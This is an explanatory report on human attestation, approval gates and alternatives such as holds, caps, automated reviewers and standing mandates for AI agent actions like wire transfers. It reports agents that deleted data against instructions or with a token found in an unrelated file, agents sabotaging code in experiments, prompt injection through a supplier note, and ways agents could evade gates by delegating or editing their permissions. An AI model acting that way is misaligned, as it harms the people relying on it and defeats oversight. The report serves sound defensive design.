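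When Claude presents a plan for approval instead of a single command, users reject 39% of the plans. This is the most encouraging figure in Anthropic's data for anyone who favours attestation, because the same people who routinely approve commands evidently reject many plans.

People may read plans carefully partly because plans are rarer and matter more. But the tasks also differ, because reviewing a plan is mainly a matter of making a decision, whereas answering a permission prompt depends on whether the command is in fact safe. People could be good at the first judgement and still bad at the second.

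A user may also reject a good plan because they changed their mind or forgot to mention a requirement, and sending it back takes only a sentence of typing. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were wrong, or how many wrong plans got through. So the 39% shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes, but not whether they catch errors.

Plan approval can't replace an attestation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a design in which the user decides once whether to approve an abstract plan and isn't prompted again at each step. A manager who approves "pay this month's suppliers" has agreed to the aim but hasn't seen the account numbers.

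People seem to like being asked to confirm an agent's work partway through a task. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut the time to finish by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Those figures measure speed and preference, not whether anyone caught a dangerous action.

### How far the 13.6% carries over

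Jordan Chen, signing for a $2.4 million wire, should be more careful than the testers were, though nobody knows by how much. The testers worked in a supplied environment, where a deleted file belonged to nobody they knew, and they answered dozens of prompts without putting their names on anything. Chen would see a few requests a day, would know the supplier, and would have to explain the payment if it went wrong.

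Two other differences make it harder for Chen to catch a wrong request. The testers' commands were plainly dangerous, whereas a forged invoice looks like any other invoice. Chen may also see wrong requests so rarely that it is hard to keep looking for them. If Chen signs eight requests a week and 1% of them are wrong, a wrong one will come up about once every three months, on average.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making automated review the default in its own product, so it had an interest in people scoring low. That is no reason to think the figures are false, but it makes the details more important, and some are missing. The article calls the participants "professional testers", while a chart caption reproduced on the weblog of Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls them "paid developers". Their experience in reading shell commands presumably varied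 a good deal, and the article doesn't break down the results by experience.

Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. His doubts are about the automated reviewer, which still let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the reviewer resists instructions planted by attackers.

Anthropic doesn't apply its result to every kind of approval, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier post, it called switching to the reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The 13.6% is therefore best read as a measure of habitual clicking. A company that uses it in the cost test for choosing which actions need an attestation should treat it as a placeholder until it has a figure for its own attesters.

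No independent team appears to have repeated the human half of the experiment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tests the automated reviewer on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests but does not cover the testers.

The nearest thing to a comparison is informal. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, far better than 13.6%. But they knew they were looking for threats, and around a third of the commands were threats. People seem to catch much more when they expect something bad, although the two groups differed in so many other ways that we can't attribute the gap to expectation alone.

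The game's players also blocked safe commands, and only about a fifth caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe ones. They refused one harmless command, which clears out old build files, nearly half the time. The threat they missed most often was a request to run one of the project's own scripts, which 65% approved. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address, but most players either didn't read the history or didn't see what it meant.

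### When reviewers get more information

One experiment comes close to testing whether it helps to show reviewers the exact action and the relevant facts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers acted as reviewers and made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe, some only because of what the agent had done earlier.

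In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer can see the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's instruction.

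Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

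Most of the large drop from 55% to 24% came from adding information. The effect of how the facts were arranged is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a cut of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30.

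Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 people per screen, all unpaid and recruited through social media, and didn't register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a finance department would normally see. Still, this is the best direct evidence for any feature of an attestation, and the feature it supports is showing people more information. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

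A good display of an agent's work can make people more confident in its wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which is not the same as having checked the answer. With only 12 participants in each study, the sizes of these effects are rough.

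In the first of the three studies, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a takeaway order, but the basket held only two. The evidence the participant had looked at was the agent's own report.

### When reviewers have time to check

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study in Singapore, shows where such reviews fail. In the study, 36 programmers each had six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The programmers could take their time and had been told that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

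They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Laziness explains few of the failures. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond running the required checks, but the extra work often couldn't have revealed the fault:

| How far the programmer got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
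| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

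The programmers' confidence did not indicate whether the fault was gone. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, the programmer rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A line on a form saying "I am satisfied that this is correct" is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The next reader would learn more from "I entered a £50 charge and a £50 refund, and the balance was zero", which the signer could honestly write only after running that test.

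The study also offers some support for choosing attesters who know the subject and giving them time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Programmers spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they noticed the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8. The extra time may not be why they noticed it, since they then had to fix it.

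Programmers also fixed more faults after seeing their results from the first three tasks, going from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may account for part of that. A recent failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 faults when the faulty task immediately followed a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the smaller group had only six people.

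Developers also miss sabotage on longer projects. Over 100 developers worked for about five hours each with agents that researchers had set up to sabotage the code, and *Coding With "Enemy"* reports that 94% failed to notice. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* puts the count at 83 of 88 sessions without a safety monitor. It adds that 9 of 16 developers accepted the malicious code even after a correct, clearly displayed warning.

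Writing rules beforehand doesn't clearly help people stop wrong actions. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by either approving each action, using an automated reviewer, or writing their own policies in advance. The self-written policies blocked the least overreach. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

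In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. According to Hossain and colleagues, who cite this work, overseeing the agent made people better at avoiding manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and required more mental effort.

### Does it help to make people accountable?

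Requiring an attestation is mainly meant to make people check an action more carefully because they must answer for it. The classic evidence on whether it does comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. This bias leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag, or to follow its advice even when other instruments contradict it.

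In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students carried out a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. Some had to answer for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed or how well they kept a target on track. A comparison group had to answer for nothing in particular.

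Students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Those accountable for something else, such as speed, didn't benefit in the same way. So an attestation probably needs more than a name on a record. If a finance team reviews its approvers' response times every month but never checks whether the payments were right, it has made them accountable for speed.

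Results from students in a simulator may not apply to a controller whose career is at stake, and an earlier study with professionals was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would be accountable. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this correlation may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

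I think professionals already feel responsible in the cockpit, so one more instruction changes little. If so, naming an attester would help most where people feel that nobody in particular is responsible, as with a shared approval queue.

### Does a second checker help?

Hospitals have far more experience than software companies with requiring two people to check one action. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient gets it, and there are two systematic reviews of the evidence.

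Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines*, found 16 articles but only one randomised trial in a working hospital. In that trial, errors fell by 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, when two nurses checked instead of one. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to support or reject double checking.

Eight years later, *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and reached much the same conclusion. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. None measured harm to patients. Across the studies, staff carried out the required second check for 52% to 97% of medicines.

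A likely reason for the weak results is that the second person often doesn't check independently. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double check. In 92.5% of those cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and the two checked independently in only 1%. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

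The hospital evidence therefore counts against simply adding a second signature. It barely tests two people working separately, because that rarely happened. It favours hiding the first approver's answer from the second or splitting the facts between them, but nobody knows whether either would catch more bad payments.

A second person can also trust the machine too much. In another simulator experiment (*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, 2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the computer missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training that told participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems.

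### Does signing a declaration make people more honest?

For several years, signing a declaration before filling in a form seemed to make people answer more honestly than signing it afterwards. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that in one laboratory experiment, 37% of people who signed first overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed last. They also reported that in a field study with a car insurer, customers who signed first declared about 10% more miles driven, which would tend to raise their premiums.

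In 2020, the original authors and two colleagues reported that signing first made no difference in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a close repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. In August 2021, the research blog *Data Colada* published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

A company should therefore not expect moving the signature box to the top of the form to have any effect. These experiments mainly tested where people signed, so they don't show that signatures don't work. The wording of a promise may matter. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money, and ten of the oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

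But all of these people already knew the truth about their own mileage, puzzles or income, and the only issue was whether they would report it. Chen has to find out whether an account number is right. An oath might discourage Chen from claiming a phone call that never happened, but it wouldn't help Chen notice a forged invoice. Swearing an oath didn't make the mortgage employees check their files, either.

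### The trial nobody has run

| Feature of an attestation | Evidence that it helps people catch wrong actions |
|---|---|
| The screen shows the exact action, the original instruction and earlier steps | Some, from one small experiment with agents |
| The attester knows the subject and has time | Some, but only correlations from 36 programmers |
| Requests are few | Weak, from the fall in catches during long sessions |
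| The attester answers for accuracy | Some, from students in a simulator, but not from pilots |
| The attester states a specific check | Indirect. Specific checks find faults, but nobody has tested a rule requiring people to state them |
| A second person approves | Mixed for medicines, with almost no data on truly independent checks |
| The record carries a name and signature | None |

The last row is a problem for attestation, because the name and the signature are what define it. They can still establish who made the decision, but they are untested as a way to prevent errors.

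The gap is partly due to how researchers study oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu observe in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. The missing trial would randomly assign people who approve payments or deletions in their jobs to one of four procedures: clicking "approve", signing by name, signing by name with a statement of what they checked, or signing with that statement and having a second checker who can't see the first answer. The screen would have to show everyone the same facts, or the effect of a better display could be mistaken for the effect of a signature.

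The researchers would plant wrong requests, with the executor set to refuse them even if someone signed. These requests would need to be rare and look ordinary. Suppose people stop 13.6% of them when approval takes only a click and 25% when it requires a full attestation. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would require about 190 people in each group, with one planted request each. Using fewer people and more planted requests per person would be cheaper, but the attesters might start to expect them.

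The trial should count the wrong requests people stop, the good requests they refuse, and the minutes they spend. It should also compare their statements with independent records, such as the phone log, to find out whether people who wrote "I rang the supplier" actually did.

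## What can replace or supplement a person's attestation?

Other safeguards can replace a person's attestation for most agent actions, often at lower cost. A company can make actions reversible, set hard limits, use an automated reviewer or sign a standing mandate. But none of these makes a named person answer for a particular decision, so a few actions need an attestation as well.

### The case against requiring approval

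Anthropic argued against a mandate in February 2026. It said that it is too early for rules to prescribe how people and agents interact, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic would instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Experienced users tend to approve less and interrupt more, which gives this argument some support. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Step-by-step approval is also impractical for long tasks, since approving 500 steps at thirty seconds each would take a person more than four hours.

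A mandate could also lock in a poor safeguard. If a law had required a person to click to approve every command, companies would still have to rely on those clicks, even though an automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. People who tire of prompts may also switch off all checks. Anthropic reports that the payroll software company Gusto adopted automated review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward switching them off.

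The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it can't undo an irreversible action. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and anyone watching the agent would have had to read the command, understand it and press stop in that time. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A company can't test the results of a $2.4 million wire transfer before sending it.

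Anthropic's point about friction is also much weaker against a rule that covers only a few actions, since only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. Prisma, which makes database software, recommends such a rule for agents. They must not reset a database or delete data without a person's explicit confirmation, unless the database is a temporary one created for the task.

The point about timing is harder to answer because nobody has tested signed attestations against simple clicks, so a law that specified the form of the signature now might specify the wrong one. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by listing the few actions covered and requiring a named person to answer for each, while letting companies choose the screen, the wording and the checks.

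### Four alternatives compared

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible action | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Storage, and slower payments and deletions | Whoever set the delay, and whoever had to watch for mistakes |
| Hard limit | Losses above a set size | Legitimate exceptions have to wait | Whoever set the limit |
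| Automated reviewer | Wrong actions that it recognises | Computing time, and some good actions blocked | The company that relies on it |
| Standing mandate | Actions outside the stated limits | Time to write the limits well | Whoever signed the mandate |
| Attestation, for comparison | Wrong actions that the attester notices | A person's time, and a wait | The attester, for the decision and the stated checks |

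### Making the action reversible

Unlike every kind of review, reversibility doesn't depend on someone recognising a mistake before it happens. A company can delay an action, for example by keeping an agent's emails in the outbox for ten minutes. It can also make deletions recoverable by moving the data to a hidden store instead of erasing it. Railway now does this for volumes, and Abdelwahab says it has also delayed deleting the volumes' backups.

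For payments, a company can use escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the money until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. A fraudster who invoices for goods that don't exist therefore gets nothing. Escrow is less useful against a fraudster who impersonates a real supplier, because the real supplier's goods do arrive and the buyer truthfully confirms it. To prevent that fraud, the escrow company would also have to check who owns the account it pays.

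A delay can reduce both the expected loss from an action and the value of reviewing it. In the invented example from the cost test for choosing which actions need an attestation, a $500,000 payment had a 1% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss was $5,000. If an overnight hold let the company catch 80% of wrong payments, the expected loss would fall to $1,000. A review that stops 13.6% of the remaining errors would then be worth $136 instead of $680. This assumes that the reviewer is equally good at catching the errors the hold misses, which may be too optimistic.

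A delay protects data only if the agent can't end it. If the agent's credentials let it empty the hidden store, it can destroy the data with two commands instead of one. Only a separate account that a person controls should be able to shorten the wait. A delay also doesn't protect against every harm. If a customer reads a confidential file after the ten minutes are up, the disclosure can't be undone.

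### Hard limits on amount, rate and scope

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the agent proposes. For example, a payment system might refuse payments over $10,000, payments that would bring one recipient's total for the day above $50,000, and payments to anyone who isn't on the supplier list.

These limits cap the damage but don't detect whether an action is wrong. A forged invoice for $9,000 would pass if the fraudster had already got onto the supplier list, but the company couldn't lose more than $50,000 a day to that account. The company can calculate this maximum before the agent starts work, which it couldn't do if it relied only on a reviewer that might miss any wrong action.

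Limits on scope are common in software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of Claude Code's documentation, says a rule blocking a tool applies in every mode, even the one that skips almost all other checks.

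Some limits are less firm than they sound because an automated reviewer has to recognise when they apply. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, should never approve actions classed as "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside party, but it could miss a disguised command that does this. A cap on the amount of a payment is firmer because the software only has to compare two numbers.

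A limit also blocks legitimate payments above it. If the company has to pay a supplier $60,000 today, somebody must raise the limit, and that person is making much the same decision as an attester. The company should therefore record who raised the limit, for which payment, and when it will return to normal.

### Automated review as the default

Automated review went from an experiment to a default within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview in March, and Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users in July. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reports that it became the default on 14 August. The change covered individual and team plans, and later versions extended it to terminal and code-editor sessions on other plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said most Claude apps would start using it by default for new sessions the following week.

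Anthropic's reviewer blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Cursor, the coding agent that PocketOS used, has also made an automated reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. The reviewer can read a script before deciding whether to let it run, which few people do when a prompt asks them to run one. In testing, it sometimes allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times. The developers took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear and tightened them.

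Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. An action counted as seriously harmful if it scored at least 7 out of 10, on a scale where deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

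These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode leads to more harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. About six manual sessions and seven automated ones would then contain serious harm, so the automated mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

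The sample also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded the harm. Automated review was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more careful or had safer projects. The figures are consistent with automated review being safer than having people click to approve actions, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers.

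In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded when automated review was on. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves were resisting nearly all of these attacks, so the tests provide little evidence of how much the reviewer helps.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. It reports that users of automated review on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. Even so, it advises against relying on automated review alone for high-stakes changes to live systems.

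Automated review also makes responsibility less clear. If the reviewer allows a harmful deletion, no person approved that deletion, and if the mode was on by default, perhaps no person decided to rely on the reviewer either. A company can make someone responsible for the decision to rely on the reviewer, though not for each deletion, by having a named manager choose the setting for everyone. Claude Code lets administrators do this.

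### Standing mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, shows how a standing mandate can work. In an example from the payments company Worldline's guide to an earlier version, a shopper tells an agent to buy a particular pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop when they go on sale next Tuesday, if they cost less than €250.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go through four steps:

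1. The shopper approves and signs the limits on a screen that doesn't rely on a language model. The mandate names the agent's key, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The shopper leaves. On Tuesday, the agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the exact contents and price.
3. The agent signs for that purchase with its own key and sends it with the shopper's signed limits.
4. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits.

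AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so these last checks must run in ordinary code, not a language model. The agent also may not present another purchase under the mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. Otherwise it could use one permission to buy the sneakers several times.

The standing mandate contains a real decision by an identified person, but the shopper makes it before the details of the purchase are settled. If the shopper forgets to give a size and the agent buys the wrong one for €240, the purchase is still within the mandate's limits. The shopper also can't vouch on Friday for facts that arise later, such as what the shop will charge on Tuesday, so the software has to check the price when the agent buys.

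If the shopper disputes the purchase, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what the shopper and the companies saw. AP2 doesn't cover how to resolve the dispute, so the parties still need other rules to decide who pays for the wrong sneakers.

### What oversight and waiting cost

People who want less human approval often point to its cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, says that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which gives no sample or method for it. The figure excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

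Oversight may make up a large share of an agent's cost and still cost little. In another McKinsey example, an agent costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year to bring in 2,500 new customers, and about $5,000 more if that number doubles, so each extra customer costs about $2. If oversight is 70% to 75% of that $2, and people review 10% to 20% of cases, as McKinsey expects for new bank customers, each review costs roughly $7 to $15.

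This estimate combines figures from different examples, so it is only a guide to scale. Still, $15 is far less than the $136 that reviewing the large payment was worth after an overnight hold, and far more than the 2.7 cents that reviewing a small refund was worth. McKinsey estimates that the full cost of opening a bank account can fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams overseeing the work. An agent can therefore save the bank money even when oversight is its largest running cost.

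Waiting for approval can do much more harm than taking up the reviewer's time. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, describes a hypothetical agent that finds a faulty network setting at 2 a.m. and corrects it while everyone is asleep.

Suppose a network outage costs $1,000 a minute, and an on-call engineer needs 25 minutes to wake up, log in and check the agent's repair. Waiting for the engineer's attestation would cost $25,000. If the repair has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the system would restore the old setting after ten minutes at a cost of $10,000, even a perfect reviewer would save only $500 on average, so the agent should go ahead without the attestation.

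Waking the engineer becomes worth the extra outage if the repair could erase the only copy of records worth $5 million. With the same 5% chance of a mistake, a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of wrong actions would save $34,000 on average.

A company's head of networks could sign a standing mandate in advance, allowing an agent to make a short list of reversible repairs if it saves a copy of the old settings each time. TechRadar describes an agent that fixes a network fault overnight but also makes three other changes, broader than anyone intended, which nobody notices in the morning. Such a mandate would let the approval gate block those changes. Emergencies outside the list need a separate override procedure.

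### How the measures fit together

Suppose a company makes 1,000 supplier payments a month. All the figures here are invented.

| Payment | Number a month | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000, to a known account | 900 | Standing mandate, automated review and a daily cap for each recipient |
| Over $10,000, to a known account | 80 | Standing mandate, automated review and an overnight hold |
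| Up to $100,000, to a new or changed account | 15 | Automated review, an overnight hold, and a signed statement from the supplier's bank about who owns the account |
| Over $100,000, to a new or changed account | 5 | Automated review, an overnight hold, the bank's statement and a named person's attestation |

If each attestation takes twenty minutes, the company spends less than two hours a month on attestations. Requiring one for every payment would take 333 hours.

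Suppose a fraudster sends a $2.4 million invoice in a real supplier's name but lists a different bank account. The automated reviewer may miss it because the invoice looks normal, and the bank's statement may not help if the fraudster has opened the account under a nearly identical name. The attester calls the supplier's phone number on file, but the fraudster has changed that too. During the overnight hold, the system notifies the buyer who talks to the supplier every week. The buyer knows that the supplier hasn't changed banks and stops the payment.

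A smaller fraud could still succeed. If the fraudster altered the supplier's record months ago, the company would treat the account as known, and a $9,000 invoice could be paid without anyone looking at it. The daily cap limits the loss. The finance director who signed the standing mandate accepted that risk in advance and should answer for whether the cap was sensible.

### What only a named person can do

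A delay, a cap or an automated reviewer may prevent errors better than a person can, and a company can compensate a victim without naming anyone. But only a named person can decide whether a general rule fits a particular case and then personally answer for that decision. The Business Times piece argues that a checkpoint may have to stay for accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything. The TechRadar piece warns that reviewing every action doesn't automatically create accountability.

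Suppose a bank's agent proposes closing a small charity's account because its transfers resemble money laundering. The automated reviewer agrees, and the closure falls within a standing mandate that the head of compliance signed. The bank could reopen the account later, but by then the charity may have missed its payroll. The head of compliance can explain why the rule exists, but has never looked at this charity. An attester who had read the charity's file could say why the bank thought the rule applied and whether anyone had asked the charity about the transfers.

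## How is the requirement enforced and audited?

A company enforces the requirement with software that refuses any covered action lacking a valid attestation. It audits the requirement by comparing what people signed with what the executor did, and by testing whether the signers were paying attention. The promises the company can truthfully make depend mostly on where the enforcement software is placed.

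### Where the gate sits

Schrock's July 2026 draft divides deployments into three classes by what checks the attestation: the executor, a layer between the agent and the executor, or nothing. The table applies these classes to the $2.4 million wire transfer.

| Who checks | What happens to a wire without an attestation | Who could still send it | What the company may truthfully claim |
|---|---|---|---|
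| The executor | The treasury system refuses it | Whoever controls the treasury system | "Our treasury system releases these wires only with a valid attestation" |
| A layer in between | The layer doesn't pass it on | Anyone who can change the layer's code or reach the treasury system another way | "We hold every wire the agent sends through this layer until someone attests to it" |
| Nobody | It goes out | The agent | "We keep signed records of the approvals we collect" |

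Under the draft, each receipt must state the deployment's class, and nobody may advertise a stronger one. Schrock says the most common overclaim in this field is to treat a proof about the protocol as a proof that a particular deployment can't be bypassed. But according to the August revision, the reference software doesn't yet write the class into its receipts, so a customer has to ask which class a deployment belongs to.

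In March 2026, IBM described a gate in the middle layer, built with the login company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico. A "consent engine" examines each action the agent proposes. If the action is risky, Auth0 sends the details, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor, to the responsible person through a separate channel. For the riskiest actions, that person must also tap a physical key. IBM says this gives "clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action". That claim is too strong, because the tap shows only that somebody used the key, and an agent with another route to the bank could make the transfer without a tap.

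A company can't rewrite its bank's software, so a middle layer may still be the best it can do. Schrock expects such a layer to protect well against planted instructions and an agent's mistakes, but not against an insider who can change the layer's code.

### Ways around the gate

An agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt, so the instruction alone doesn't enforce the requirement. Jason Lemkin repeatedly told Replit's agent not to change anything, and it deleted his database anyway. IMDA recommends blocking a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it.

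Even a real gate covers only the actions that pass through it. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data with an access token it found in an unrelated file, so a gate on the company's usual deployment tools wouldn't have stopped it. A gate on the treasury system won't stop an agent that can log in to the bank's website.

The most thorough remedy is to give the agent no credentials of its own. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which a gateway holds every password, key and certificate. The agent can only send the gateway structured requests, such as "upload this file", and it cannot ask for network access unless someone declared the need beforehand. The design, which is still a proposal, assumes that an attacker has completely taken over the agent, which is the right assumption for a gate.

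One of IMDA's case studies applies a similar idea to payroll. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps salaries and bank details inside secure hardware and gives its payroll agent only employee reference codes. Every action goes through that hardware, which blocks anything outside the limits the human resources director set for the month. The agent never receives account numbers, so it would be hard for it to pay anyone by another route.

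A less obvious way for an agent to get around a gate is to pass the job to another agent with looser rules. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) prevents this by requiring approval for the whole chain if any agent or service in it needs approval. It includes a proof that its algorithm follows this rule, but the proof can't cover calls that never reach the algorithm.

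An agent might also loosen its own permissions by editing its settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that addresses this risk by requiring the agent to ask before writing anywhere in the user's home directory outside the project folders. The agent may change files in those folders without asking.

Users can turn off approval gates, as some do in Claude Code, so an auditor needs to know which setting was on when the agent acted.

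### Who holds the keys and who keeps the list

Schrock recommends that each approver's signing key stay on a device the approver holds and work only after a fingerprint or PIN. A key stored in ordinary software on the approver's computer or phone is weaker but acceptable where such a device is impractical.

In some older systems, the operator of the approval service holds the key and signs for Jordan Chen after Chen logs in. The signature is only the operator's claim that Chen agreed. If Chen denies agreeing, the operator's records are the main evidence against Chen. The draft requires a label on such signatures and advises against them in new systems.

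An operator that controls the list of approvers can still add its own key under Chen's name. Schrock therefore treats any approval that relies on a list signed only by the operator as the operator's own claim, even if every approver used a personal device. The reference software doesn't apply this downgrade yet either.

If approvers hold their own keys, the supplier can truthfully claim that it can't forge their signatures. To claim that it can't obtain an unauthorised approval, it also needs a list that somebody else controls and a screen that somebody else designed.

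Before adding someone to the list, a company could require human resources to confirm who the person is and finance to confirm what they may approve. Adding an approver should also require an attestation, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise create an approver on its own. When Chen leaves, the company should deactivate Chen's entry that day but keep the old key on file, because an auditor will need it to check Chen's past signatures.

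### When nobody answers

If nobody answers the approval request in time, the agent shouldn't act. Waiting delays less work if the agent can do other tasks meanwhile. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the exact request, sends it to the approver and lets the agent continue with other tasks. After approval, the software carries out the saved request, so the agent can't change details such as the amount while the approver is deciding.

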